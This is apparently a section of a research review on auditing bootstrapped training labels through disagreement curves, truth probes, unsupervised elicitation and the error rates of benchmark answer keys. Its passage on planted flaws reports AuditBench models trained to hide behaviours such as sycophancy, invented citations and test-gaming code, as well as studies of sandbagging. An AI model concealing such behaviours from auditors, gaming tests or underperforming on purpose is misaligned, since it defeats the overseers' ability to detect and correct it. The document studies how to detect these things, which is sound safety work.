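| Exact program | Exact program | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

If disagreement rises as problems get harder, the labels may be getting worse, or the comparison model may be making more mistakes. If it stays near zero, both models may be right, or they may share an error. Falling disagreement can also be a bad sign, because both models may be giving the same default answer when a problem is too hard.

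*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) provides a real audit with a rising curve. Its training loop extends self-training to open-ended tasks such as creative writing. A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. The Judge also trains in every round, on pairs of answers where one is assumed to be better because of how the models produced it. In one type of pair, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver trains to answer tasks. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to subtasks counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

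To audit these labels, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, pick the better answer in each pair. They presented each pair in both orders and dropped ties. For Solver against Challenger, Claude's choices matched 87.9% of the labels at first but only about 66% later. They attribute this drop to harder tasks, on which both models write weak answers that differ little in quality.

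That explanation is plausible, but if the Solver's answer really is worse in a third of the pairs, a third of the labels are wrong, whether the cause is harder tasks or damage from training. The labels would be more accurate than they appear only if the outside judge made more mistakes on the harder tasks.

Having the latest Solver and Challenger answer the first-round tasks would help separate these causes. If the Solver still won about 88% of the comparisons, harder tasks would be the likely reason for the fall. If it won only 66%, the models must have changed. This test doesn't need new trusted answers, but it can't show whether the outside judge is right about the new tasks.

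By contrast, the outside judge agreed with more of the labels for subtask answers over time: only 21.1% in the first round, more than half from the fourth round, and about 70% to 80% later. Chu and colleagues conclude that the method starts to work once the Solver can handle the subtasks. This fits the rise in benchmark scores through all ten rounds. However, agreement would also rise if the assembled answers became longer and the outside judge tended to prefer long answers. Experts could test this by comparing a sample of the pairs without knowing their origin.

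### What a few anchors add

Trusted answers at each level resolve the ambiguity in the table. The carry model would get ten random 20-digit sums all right only about 1 time in 10,000, so ten anchors at that level would almost certainly reveal its errors, even if a copy agreed with every label. At three digits, ten anchors would miss the errors 39% of the time, and it would take 32 to have a 95% chance of finding one. A few anchors are therefore enough to detect frequent shared errors, but rare ones require more.

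Auditors can use their checks better if they divide each level into problems where the models agree and problems where they disagree. In the example with 1,000 problems, suppose that experts check a random 59 of the 800 agreed answers and find them all correct. The models then probably share errors on fewer than 40 of the 800 (5%). Even if the bootstrapping model is wrong on all 200 disputed problems, its error rate would be below 24%. Experts could narrow the range further by also checking some of the disputed answers. If they checked only disputed answers, the upper bound on the error rate could not fall below 80%, because all 800 agreed answers might still be wrong.

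The comparison model should also stay the same from round to round. If auditors replace it with a newer one, the curve may move even though the labels haven't changed.

### How to measure difficulty

A disagreement curve depends on how difficulty is measured. Most scales use human ideas of difficulty, such as school grade or number of reasoning steps. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how well language models had done on them, using published results from 4,354 to 5,870 models per benchmark.

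They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *β* correctly with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *β*)</sup>)

The probability of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when ability is two units higher, and 12% when it is two units lower. As a check, the researchers tested Qwen3 models that had not been used in the ranking, and their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

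Human measures of difficulty predicted this ranking poorly. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on school mathematics problems but at −0.08 on competition problems. On a broad multiple-choice exam, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for the models. A difficulty level that looks uniform to a person may therefore mix problems that are easy and hard for a model, which would flatten the disagreement curve and hide the point where labels start to fail.

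Kordi and colleagues also trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one tenth of the questions at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on questions of similar difficulty, helped less as the gap grew, and sometimes left the model worse than before when the gap was large. Hase and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on easy examples usually recovered most of the benefit of training on hard ones. The studies' different difficulty scales may explain part of the difference, since examples that are easy for people can be hard for a model. The newer result gives auditors a reason not to assume that good performance on easy anchors will carry over to problems several levels harder.

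Ranking problems by model results requires an answer key, which is a drawback for bootstrapping. A mistake in the key can also make a question look very hard, because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. Without a key, an auditor might rank problems by how much models disagree on them. But problems on which models make the same mistake would then count as easy, and those mistakes would end up in the difficulty levels that get the least checking.

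It is safer to fix the difficulty levels before the loop starts, using a measure that doesn't depend on the models' agreement, such as the number of digits or the hours of expert work. The auditor can then use anchors to check whether accuracy falls from one level to the next. If it doesn't, the scale isn't tracking difficulty for the model, and the auditor should spread checks over all levels instead of concentrating them on the highest ones.

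## Auditing a model's internal representations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, may contain information about the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. If right and wrong answers produce consistently different activations, a probe trained on easy problems with reliable labels might flag wrong labels on hard ones. Probes take little compute, so auditors could apply one to every bootstrapped label. But the method only works if the pattern in the easy problems also holds for the hard ones, and if the activations of a model that follows a false rule still contain some information about the truth.

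### Training and scoring a linear probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of activations for every word or word fragment. Researchers train a linear probe on one layer:

1. Write the anchors as statements, some true and some false, such as "147 + 293 = 440" and "147 + 293 = 430".
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations at its last word or punctuation mark. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per layer.
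3. Find the weights that best separate the true statements from the false ones.
4. Keep the weights fixed and use them to score statements made from the bootstrapped labels on harder problems.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write the probe as

probability that the statement is true = *σ*(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), with *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

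Here *h* is the list of activations for the statement, *μ* is the average of *h* over the training statements, and *w* is the list of weights, which researchers call a truth direction. A simpler method, difference-in-means, sets *w* to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false statements.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

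### Quirky models

The best-known test of probes as a check on systematic errors comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a false rule when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, the model judged whether a sum was right. Bob's rule accepted only the true answer with its first digit raised by one, so the model would accept 147 + 255 = 502 and reject 402. The study covered 12 such tasks and eight open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

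They trained probes only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set, and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. Difficulty in addition was the size of the smaller number. To score the transfer, they used

gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, which is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, averaged 0.53. The ceiling, which is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, averaged 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

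The same probe recovered 81% of the gap in addition, 49% in subtraction and 40% in science questions. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, whereas some on later layers tracked the answer the model was about to give. Both kinds fit Alice's questions equally well because her answers were correct.

Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection, which looks for unusual activations instead of wrong answers. They recorded the scores of probes on all layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question's scores were from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95, averaged over tasks. The detector can't have been reacting only to the name "Bob", because it did worse on the three tasks where the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob.

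These results showed that a model can output a false answer and still represent the true one. But training had taught every model both the correct answers and the false rule. In a bootstrapping loop, the model may never have seen correct answers at the new difficulty level.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Anyone who trains on trusted labels has to decide how to spend a labelling budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) compared expensive, correct labels with cheap, often incorrect labels from a small model. They priced the labels at $1 and $0.10 in an imaginary currency, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the cheap labels and then the correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget. They trained the whole model as a classifier, but the same choice arises when training a probe.

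| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels, as share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best with a small budget, buying only good labels worked best with a large one, and a mixture worked best in between. With a budget of $257, if 90% of the labels are cheap, about half the money is spent on each kind. At that budget, buying the good labels for the examples where the model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. Like low-agreement sampling, though, this would miss errors that the model makes with confidence.

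The small model that produced the cheap labels had trained on 8,000 correct answers, which add to the cost of those labels. Mallen and Belrose studied only yes-or-no tasks and did not test how to reach accuracy above 99%, which an audit for rare errors might need.

Later work showed that a model can sometimes do well without any correct labels, but mainly when it already knows the task. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models label about 2,000 examples, forced the labels to be logically consistent and trained the models on them. This recovered 91% to 99% of the benefit of training on correct labels. With about 30,000 examples, correct labels added roughly 10 more percentage points, while the models' own labels mostly added nothing or made accuracy collapse to 50–55%. They argue that a small training set brings out what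 the model already knows, while a large one also teaches it something new. A probe is closer to the small-set case because it can only read information already in the activations.

### Transfer to harder problems

Poulis and colleagues tested how well a truth direction generalizes to problems that need more steps. They used statements about which cities are in which countries, statements about the number of such cities, and arithmetic with one to three operations. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

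A probe trained on counting statements about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the model's activations did contain information about the harder statements, but the two-city probe detected little of it. In arithmetic, a probe trained on expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on expressions with three.

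High accuracy at the difficulty level used for training did not guarantee that a probe would transfer, even to other statements of similar difficulty. From the fourth layer onwards, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on others of that form. But on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes on layers 4 to 10 labeled almost all true statements false and almost all false statements true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

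These results are less encouraging than those from the quirky models, perhaps because the two studies define difficulty differently. Adding larger numbers is still addition, but counting five cities requires the model to keep track of intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that longer statements could also explain part of the drop. They tested only linear probes on the last position, in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so better probes might transfer further.

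Other work disagrees on how general truth directions are:

- *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally fail on new tasks, although some pairs of tasks do share features.
- *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked when two statements were joined by "and", and somewhat less well when they were joined by "or".
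- *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. A predictor that used only the question's text did slightly better on familiar data, but the probe held up better on new data. This suggests that the activations contain more than a record of the topic.
- *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a more or less formal style barely affected probes on medical questions, but that negation and a change of text collection did.

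*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) could reconcile some of these results. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes scored above 0.95 on the type of statement they were trained on. Probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each of them. A general truth direction may therefore exist, but finding it took labelled examples of each type.

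### Salient features, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Most tests of these methods use tidy datasets. The true and false examples are equally common, every question has an answer, and no other feature stands out more than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that break each of these conditions. They tested methods that use no correct labels for the hard task, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters:

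- Prompting methods ask the model whether a claim is true. In the bootstrapped version, the model's earlier answers serve as examples in the next prompt.
- Unsupervised probes look for a direction that separates a claim followed by "True" from the same claim followed by "False". Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for one that gives the two versions confident, opposite scores. Another method takes the direction in which the two versions differ most.
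- An easy-to-hard probe trains on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.
- Ensembles combine up to 256 probes, and hybrid methods mix unsupervised training with the easy labelled statements.

For the first challenge, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods lost the most accuracy when the distraction was a person's opinion, which is also the most likely distraction in text about a disputed question.

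In another test, the prompt asked the model whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted the statements by whether they were left-wing or right-wing. Ensembles built from the directions of greatest difference avoided this mistake. But when the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, the same ensembles tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness. An auditor therefore can't assume that an ensemble that works on one task will work on another.

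The second challenge was unbalanced data, which matters for bootstrapping because most labels in a working loop should be correct. Before training, CCS subtracts the average activations of the "True" versions from each "True" version, and does the same for the "False" versions, to remove the effect of the added word. But if every claim is correct, every "True" version is right and every "False" version is wrong, so the subtraction also removes information about truth. As expected, CCS did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions. But it did about as well as usual, or better, when trained only on incorrect ones, so this explanation is incomplete.

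Canavan and colleagues also tried to separate safe sequences of computer commands from sequences that install malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those sequences, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the smaller one. The 0.87 may be too high, because 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones contained commands from a weaker model, and a probe could have used such differences in style.

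The third challenge mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and spread the mathematics scores widely. The researchers measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics scores) / Var(all scores)

where the two kinds of claim have equal weight. The value is 50% if both kinds get the same distribution of scores, and approaches 100% if every opinion gets the same middling score. Although some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, no method without correct labels reached 60%. In their own summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they report that the bootstrapped prompts ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct. A loop like R-Zero, whose model also writes unanswerable questions, could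 face the same problem.

Neither ensembling nor mixing in easy labelled data was reliable across the three challenges. Performance in practice might be worse, since the researchers used known answers to decide which end of an unsupervised direction meant "true". They did not test methods that retrain the whole model, and combining mathematics with politics is artificial. Still, they could detect these failures only because they had the correct answers for the test data. Without those answers, a probe that sorts statements by politics produces confident scores that look like any other probe's.

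### Searching for planted flaws

Probes test labels one at a time. Auditors can also use interpretability tools, which inspect or change a model's activations, to look for a general flaw and describe it. To measure how well this works, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask an auditor to find it without saying what it is.

In the largest such test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users' mistakes, inventing citations or writing code that only appears to pass its tests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The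 researchers ran each combination of target and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Making the target continue many prepared openings of its own replies | 51.6% |
| Making the target write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Making the target continue many plain texts | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools work without access to the model's activations. Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. When the training against confession was stronger, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points.

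Tools that read a model's activations made a large difference in some cases. In one document-trained model with a bias against regulating AI, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a second model trained to describe activations in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. Relevant features were not always enough, though. For the model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder found features about programming problems, but the auditor still asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

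AuditBench measures hit rates but not false-alarm rates. All 56 of its models have a planted flaw, and an auditor is not penalised for nine wrong guesses. There is evidence that false alarms occur, since models steered towards honesty often generated false confessions of faults, which the auditor wasted time investigating. A real audit would also need results from models without a planted flaw.

Tests with human auditors are smaller. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a test in which one team tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The researchers could not estimate a detection rate from a single team. Probes looked promising only in analyses the researchers ran after learning which models were underperforming, and they warn that this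 is not strong evidence that probes would have worked in the blind test.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) took on a simpler task. They recovered a secret word from a model, both with interpretability tools and by questioning it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) brings out planted behaviours by briefly retraining a small part of the model. The method does not require knowing what triggers the behaviours, but the paper does not yet compare it with other audits.

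Planted flaws may be easier to find than errors that develop over many rounds of bootstrapping. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

### When the model has learned the false rule

The main objection to internal audits is that the model may contain no better answer to find. The carry model writes 302 for 147 + 255 because its only method of adding gives 302. If nothing inside it computes 402, the activations for "147 + 255 = 302" may look just like those for a correct sum. Results from the quirky models don't address this objection, because those models' training included correct answers.

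A probe may also learn what people would say instead of what is true. The anchors can't distinguish the two because they match on easy problems and differ only on hard problems that people usually get wrong. The professor experiment shows this is a practical risk, and Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which CCS followed the opinion of a character in the prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues expect their self-labelling methods to fail where false human beliefs are consistent and salient.

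One reply is that models often do have some signal of their own repeated errors. Tan and colleagues' probes did much better than guessing on self-consistent errors. But the right answers to their science and trivia questions were probably in the models' original training text, which is less likely for unsolved research problems.

Another reply is that a probe can be useful without finding the truth. The carry model has to read the digits, so its activations probably contain enough information to identify sums with a column that adds up to 9. A probe could learn that answers to these sums are often wrong, even if the model can't solve them. But it would need anchors that include such errors, not just easy ones that the model answers correctly.

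Mallen and colleagues argue that a probe doesn't need to be more accurate than the model or the human experts, as long as it makes different mistakes. As with a second model, though, auditors need known answers to check whether the mistakes differ.

Auditors can test whether a probe follows human opinion by using anchors on which a popular belief is known to be false. If the probe labels the belief as true, auditors should not trust it on disputed questions. Failing this test is stronger evidence than passing it, because the model's training data may include corrections of well-known misconceptions but not of errors that experts still make.

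These replies make probes worth trying where the model already has relevant knowledge. They are much weaker for problems that come late in a bootstrapping loop, where the objection is strongest.

### Using a probe to direct expert checks

Suppose a batch of 10,000 labels contains 900 errors, and an auditor uses a probe to flag the 2,000 most suspicious. The table shows what to expect if the probe's scores for right and wrong labels follow two bell curves of equal width.

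| AUROC of the probe | Errors among the 2,000 flagged labels | Errors among the other 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | about 510 (25%) | about 390 (5%) |
| 0.57 | about 240 (12%) | about 660 (8%) |
| 0.50 | 180 (9%) | 720 (9%) |

With a probe as good as the best one on the quirky models, an expert who checked 100 flagged labels would find about 25 errors, compared with nine in a random sample. With a probe as poor as the one that Poulis and colleagues moved from two cities to five, the expert would find about 12. The auditor might then conclude that the batch has few errors, when in fact the probe has stopped working.

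Distinguishing these cases requires trusted answers at the same difficulty level. With 30 right and 30 wrong labels, the usual approximation for the standard error of an AUROC gives a 95% margin of about ±0.11 for a true value of 0.82 and ±0.15 for 0.57. That is enough to tell a good probe from a nearly useless one. But if 9% of the labels are wrong, finding 30 errors takes about 330 random checks, which already measure the batch's error rate to within about 3 percentage points without the probe.

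Probes are therefore more useful for finding errors than for measuring how common they are. As with other targeted sampling, the auditor also needs to check a random sample of the unflagged labels. The probe's scores can replace a judge model's verdicts in prediction-powered inference.

The auditor needs held-out anchors to test the probe and has to repeat the test as the loop continues. Each round changes the model's activations, so probe weights that worked on one version may fail on the next. For example, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes transferred much better between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods in base models than in the chat versions trained from them.

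## Error rates and costs of expert answer keys

Spot checks, held-out problems, judge models and probes all depend on an answer key, the reference answers that experts supply for a set of problems. A program can write the key for arithmetic, but people have to write it for hard questions in mathematics, science and programming, and they make many mistakes. Benchmarks, the problem sets that developers use to compare models, provide the best record of these mistakes because outsiders examine them and their makers publish corrections.

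### How often the keys were wrong

FrontierMath, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of original mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version of June 2026 fixed 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. This figure may include non-fatal errors. The share corrected or removed was slightly lower in Tier 4, the 50 hardest problems (19, or 38%), than among the other 300 (128, or 43%).

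SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a bug and changes the code. The answer key is a set of hidden tests that check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, so this isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, and some of the 362 unaudited tasks may also be flawed.

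OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decisions, and this review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task, and their reviews found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

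Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions with one of those tools and a team of experts. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, the review covered 321 questions, and the literature supported about half of the answers and left about a fifth open to interpretation.

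In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. Many of the revised questions had a correct answer but a faulty worked solution, so the share of wrong answers is much lower than these figures might suggest.

### Wrong answers, faulty questions and faulty tests

Some keys give the wrong answer. One question in Humanity's Last Exam was about speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the larger model accepts a word if both models are identical. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but the key gave a rate below 1 because hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two roles. In five scientific subjects, Zhai and colleagues found that wrong answers made up roughly 70% to 97% of the faults in the answers.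 The rest were incomplete, vague or badly formatted.

In other cases the error is in the question. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that the first public example problem in FrontierMath contained a formula that made no sense, and that apparently nobody told the benchmark's makers until a reader did. Several models correctly solved another public problem as written, but the key gave the answer to the problem its author had meant to write.

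The type of fault determines how much work a correction takes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026. One was to a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade stored answers. The other was to an incorrect problem statement, which required running the models on the problem again.

Ambiguous questions are more common in some subjects than others. Among the questions that failed Zhai and colleagues' first screening, over 92% of the mathematics and biology problems were well posed, but 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology answers were wrong. For about two-thirds to three-quarters of these questions in physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers could not determine whether the answer was right. Auditors can't use such answers to check labels, though they can correct answers known to be wrong.

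In programming benchmarks, the main problem is tests that reject correct solutions. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that required details the task description didn't mention. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests that checked for features beyond those in the description. In one of these tasks, the tests covered three bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

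Tests can also accept incorrect work. This fault is more dangerous in a bootstrapping loop because wrong labels would pass as correct. It was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the agent review found it in only 4.1%.

Models also appear to pass tasks with other faults. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks had no known fault and another 9.4% were too lenient, for a total of 75.3%. But the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so the model with that score must have passed at least 5% of the tasks despite some other fault. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or seen the original solutions in training. There is evidence of training exposure in SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled the release notes of the software it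 was fixing.

### Why hard questions collect errors

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was meant to contain questions that models couldn't answer, so its first filter tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if they got it right. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 logged attempts. Since a wrong key makes a question look hard, this filter is more likely to let through questions with wrong keys.

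Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong key. The models fail all 50, along with 15% of the 950 questions that have a correct key, which is about 143. The filter keeps these 193 questions, or 19% of the submissions, which is roughly the share that passed in reality. Of the questions kept, 26% have a wrong key. These error rates are invented, but they show how a filter for difficulty can turn a fairly good collection into one with as many errors as FutureHouse found.

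Each question got one to three expert reviews in the first round, which could have removed the faulty ones. But the experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

A developer who collects anchors that the current model gets wrong runs the same risk. Those anchors will include an unusually large share of the faulty anchors, even though they look the most useful for finding systematic errors.

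Careful review reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes building the benchmark from 1,699 tasks in an older collection. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them reported a serious fault. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, including some good ones, but at least 16.4% of the final 500 still had serious flaws.

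Flawed tasks can remain even after three reviewers have screened them. Suppose 600 of 1,000 tasks are flawed, each reviewer catches 60% of the flawed ones, and a task is discarded if any reviewer flags it. If the reviewers miss flaws independently, all three miss 6.4% of the flawed tasks (0.4³). About 38 flawed tasks then remain alongside the 400 good ones and make up about 9% of the result. The share is higher if reviewers tend to overlook the same flaws or also discard good tasks.

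### What the keys cost

Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 questions, not counting the cost of reviewing, the later checks or Zhai and colleagues' revision. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. FutureHouse believes the way the benchmark rewarded questions led to the errors.

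For the two programming benchmarks, OpenAI gives numbers of reviewers but no fees or hours.

| Work | Tasks reviewed | Reviewers per task | Reviews in total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building SWE-bench Verified | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 | 500 tasks |
| Auditing SWE-bench Verified | 138 | at least 6 | at least 828 | 82 flawed tasks found |
| Auditing SWE-bench Pro | 286 | 5 | 1,430 | 249 broken tasks found |

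Each task in SWE-bench Verified took about ten reviews to produce, and the later audit took about ten more for each flaw it found. If one review takes half an hour, the 93 developers spent about 2,500 hours building the set. They only reviewed the quality of tasks whose descriptions, solutions and tests already existed.

Grading proofs takes money and expert time because there is no short answer key to check them against. First Proof, a test of AI models on mathematical research problems, paid expert graders to meet at Harvard for two days. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American.

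### When the labels are better than the key

These error rates affect how to interpret a mismatch between a label and the key. Suppose an auditor compares 10,000 bootstrapped labels with a key, where 3% of the labels and 5% of the key's answers are wrong and the errors are independent.

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 9,215 | 485 |
| Label wrong | 285 | 15 |

If the label and the key never give the same wrong answer, the auditor records 785 mismatches. The label is right in 485 of them, or 62%. An auditor who trusted the key would report a label error rate of 7.9%, more than twice the true 3%.

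If the auditor knows how often the key is wrong, the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues use for judge models simplifies to

*e* = (*m* − *k*) / (1 − *k*)

Here *e* is the labels' error rate, *m* is the mismatch rate and *k* is the key's error rate. In the example, *e* is (7.85% − 5%)/0.95, or 3%. This estimate is very sensitive to *k*. With the same mismatches, an auditor who assumed *k* was 4% would estimate *e* at about 4%, and one who assumed 6% would estimate it at about 2%. The formula also doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

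A faulty key can still reveal drift if its error rate stays the same. With a key that is wrong on 5% of problems, doubling the labels' error rate from 3% to 6% raises mismatches from 7.9% to 10.7%, which is almost the full 3-point increase. But if the key's error rate rises from 5% to 15% as problems get harder, mismatches rise from 7.9% to 17.6% even though the labels are as good as before. An auditor would see this as drift and might stop a loop that was working. Keys don't always get worse with difficulty, since the two parts of FrontierMath had similar error rates, but Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so a difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

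For these reasons, each mismatch needs a second judgement, which takes much less work than rechecking the whole key. In an audit of 300 labels with the error rates above, experts would have to recheck about 24 mismatches, and about nine of them would be real label errors.

### Double review and adjudication

In double review, two experts judge the same item separately. Adjudication is the step that follows when they disagree, in which another expert or a panel decides. An auditor could handle mismatches this way:

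1. A second expert sees the question and the two answers in random order, without knowing which is the key. The expert can choose either answer, reject both or reject the question.
2. If the second expert rejects the key's answer, a third expert reviews the reasons and decides.
3. If the third expert can't decide, the item counts as unresolved.

Hiding the source of an answer matters because people tend to defer to an official answer or to a model they think is better than they are. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers formed their own opinion from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams propose repairs independently, and a final group of experts then chose between the proposals or combined them. Each question they couldn't resolve is marked with the expertise it would need.

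An audit report should include unresolved items, because leaving them out would make the result look more certain than it is. If nine of 300 labels in a sample are wrong and six are unresolved, the sample's error rate is between 3% and 5%.

The reported error rate can depend more on the rule for combining reviews than on the questions themselves. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 15% of the questions are faulty and each reviewer independently flags 70% of the faulty questions and 10% of the sound ones.

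| A question counts as faulty if flagged by | Faulty questions caught | Sound questions wrongly flagged | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer | 70% | 10% | 19% |
| Any of three reviewers | 97% | 27% | 38% |
| At least two of three | 78% | 3% | 14% |

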